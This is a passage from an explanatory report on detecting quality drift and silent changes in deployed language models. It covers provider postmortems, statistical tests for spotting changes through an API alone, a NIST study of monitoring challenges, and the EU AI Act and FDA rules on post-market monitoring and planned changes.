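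A comparison of this kind needs a measure of ordinary variation, because language models often answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Chen and colleagues measured this variation and found that the same version gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. In another of their mathematical tests, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, far more than repetition alone would explain.

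### When the model is the same but the service fails

A provider can also degrade a model's answers without meaning to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One was a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how the company balanced traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users were affected much more than the average user.

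Two more faults appeared in late August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make the system skip the most likely next word. It came from a bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips. Engineers had unknowingly masked this bug since December with a workaround for a related problem, and they exposed it when they removed the workaround.

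Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage. A fault that affects few requests may barely change average accuracy. Suppose a fault halves accuracy on the requests it affects, from 90% to 45%. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.36 points, which is less than the typical error of almost a point on a 1,000-question test. If it affects 16%, overall accuracy falls by 7.2 points, which is easy to see. The further reasons Anthropic gives are that its evaluations were noisy, that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another.

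Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other changes. Retraining would not have helped, and a drift test on the requests would have found nothing, because neither the model's parameters nor the users' requests had caused the problem. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Similar complaints about Claude Code followed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three problems in the product built around the model and says the underlying service was unaffected this time. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed the change after users objected. A bug had made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third cause was a new instruction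 to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic reversed the instruction four days after introducing it. The company now plans to test every change to these standing instructions more broadly, and to release gradually, after a trial period, any change that might reduce quality. A retrained spam filter needs the same precautions, and this example shows why they should also apply to a two-sentence edit of a prompt.

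### Detecting silent changes from outside

Both accounts come from the provider, and customers can't inspect its servers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect changes through the API alone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a two-sample problem. They compared a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, using maximum mean discrepancy, the similarity-based test described earlier. In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered at one address) that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the versions Meta released. These weren't necessarily worse, since a provider may have good reasons to compress or adjust a model.

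This test needs many answers, so running it every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this several times. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average values for token $i$ before and after a possible change, and $m$ tokens appear in the results, they calculate

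$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

Averaging matters because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged. As with maximum mean discrepancy, the test compares $S$ with its values on random splits of the pooled results to determine whether $S$ is unusually large.

On 290 altered versions of five small models, this method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' method. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, instead of $146. The method could detect a single step of further training on one example. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

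A later method needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If only two tokens compete and the model's scores for them differ by $g$, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 0.001 and an exact tie, the model picks each token half the time. If an update raises one score by just 0.01, the model picks that token more than 99.99% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, where the scores might differ by 2, the same update changes nothing visible. To find tied prompts, the researchers send random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get different answers. On most of the services they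 tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method cost a thirtieth as much as comparable ones that read only text.

This sensitivity is a drawback when harmless differences are common. Honest providers of the same open model choose different temperatures and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these choices from secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts one temperature to remove any difference shared by the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out.

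When a provider diverted 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. But it almost entirely missed one substitute, an older release of the same model served by the developer itself. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected a 10% diversion, even with 400 requests, and detected a 25% diversion only 7% of the time. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it cannot test models whose developers keep them private.

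These tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse for a particular task. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, ten test requests would include an affected one only about 8% of the time. A customer could use a cheap test to decide when to run the saved prompts from its own product, but would still need to run those prompts on a schedule.

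### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners where monitoring falls short. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, its staff held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
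- operations, or whether the service is reliable
- human factors, including how people use and understand the system
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and policies
- large-scale effects on people

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale, and whether anyone had set a performance baseline. They wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a repair, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. They also complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to check live outputs against. The literature also describes such labels as often late, expensive or unavailable. User feedback is an imperfect substitute because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

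Rao and colleagues also report that monitoring methods generally lack trusted standards. Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, how often, and whether the effort should depend on the risk. Deciding who should monitor is a practical problem for a company that builds on a rented model, because often only the provider can see the servers and only the company can see the task.

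A qualitative study like this is good evidence that a problem exists and that experienced people recognize it, but it can't establish how common the problem is or which remedy works. The two smaller workshops were by invitation, the quotations come from notes instead of recordings, and the literature search began with papers that the agency's experts already knew. Counts of comments measure what people talked about. Few comments concerned compliance, which could mean that compliance is easy, that few lawyers attended, or that participants preferred not to discuss it. The study is therefore most useful as a list of questions for an operator to settle before the first alarm.

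### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training, as in the hospital example. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs.

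Article 72 requires providers, here meaning the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to monitor it afterwards. A provider must have a documented plan and must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, in proportion to the risks, to check that the system still meets the law's requirements. A company that sells a hiring tool built on a rented language model would normally be the provider, so it couldn't leave all the monitoring to the model's developer.

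Neither article specifies a drift test, an error rate or a tolerance. This flexibility is sensible, because an error rate that is tolerable for one use would be unacceptable for another. It also means a provider could technically comply with Article 72 using a weak monitor, such as one that tracks only inputs, unless standards or regulators require more.

Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covered. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

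### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from careless retraining, but it can also keep an outdated model in use during the review.

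Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain an X-ray model on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the retrained model passes a specified test on fresh cases from several hospitals.

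Such a plan sets the response to a foreseeable shift before an alarm puts anyone under pressure. It helps less with an unforeseen shift, because a change outside the plan may need a new review. Similarly, under the EU law, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

A change control plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when a device needs changing. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duty. Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline, because a single missed diagnosis rarely looks like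 a malfunction.
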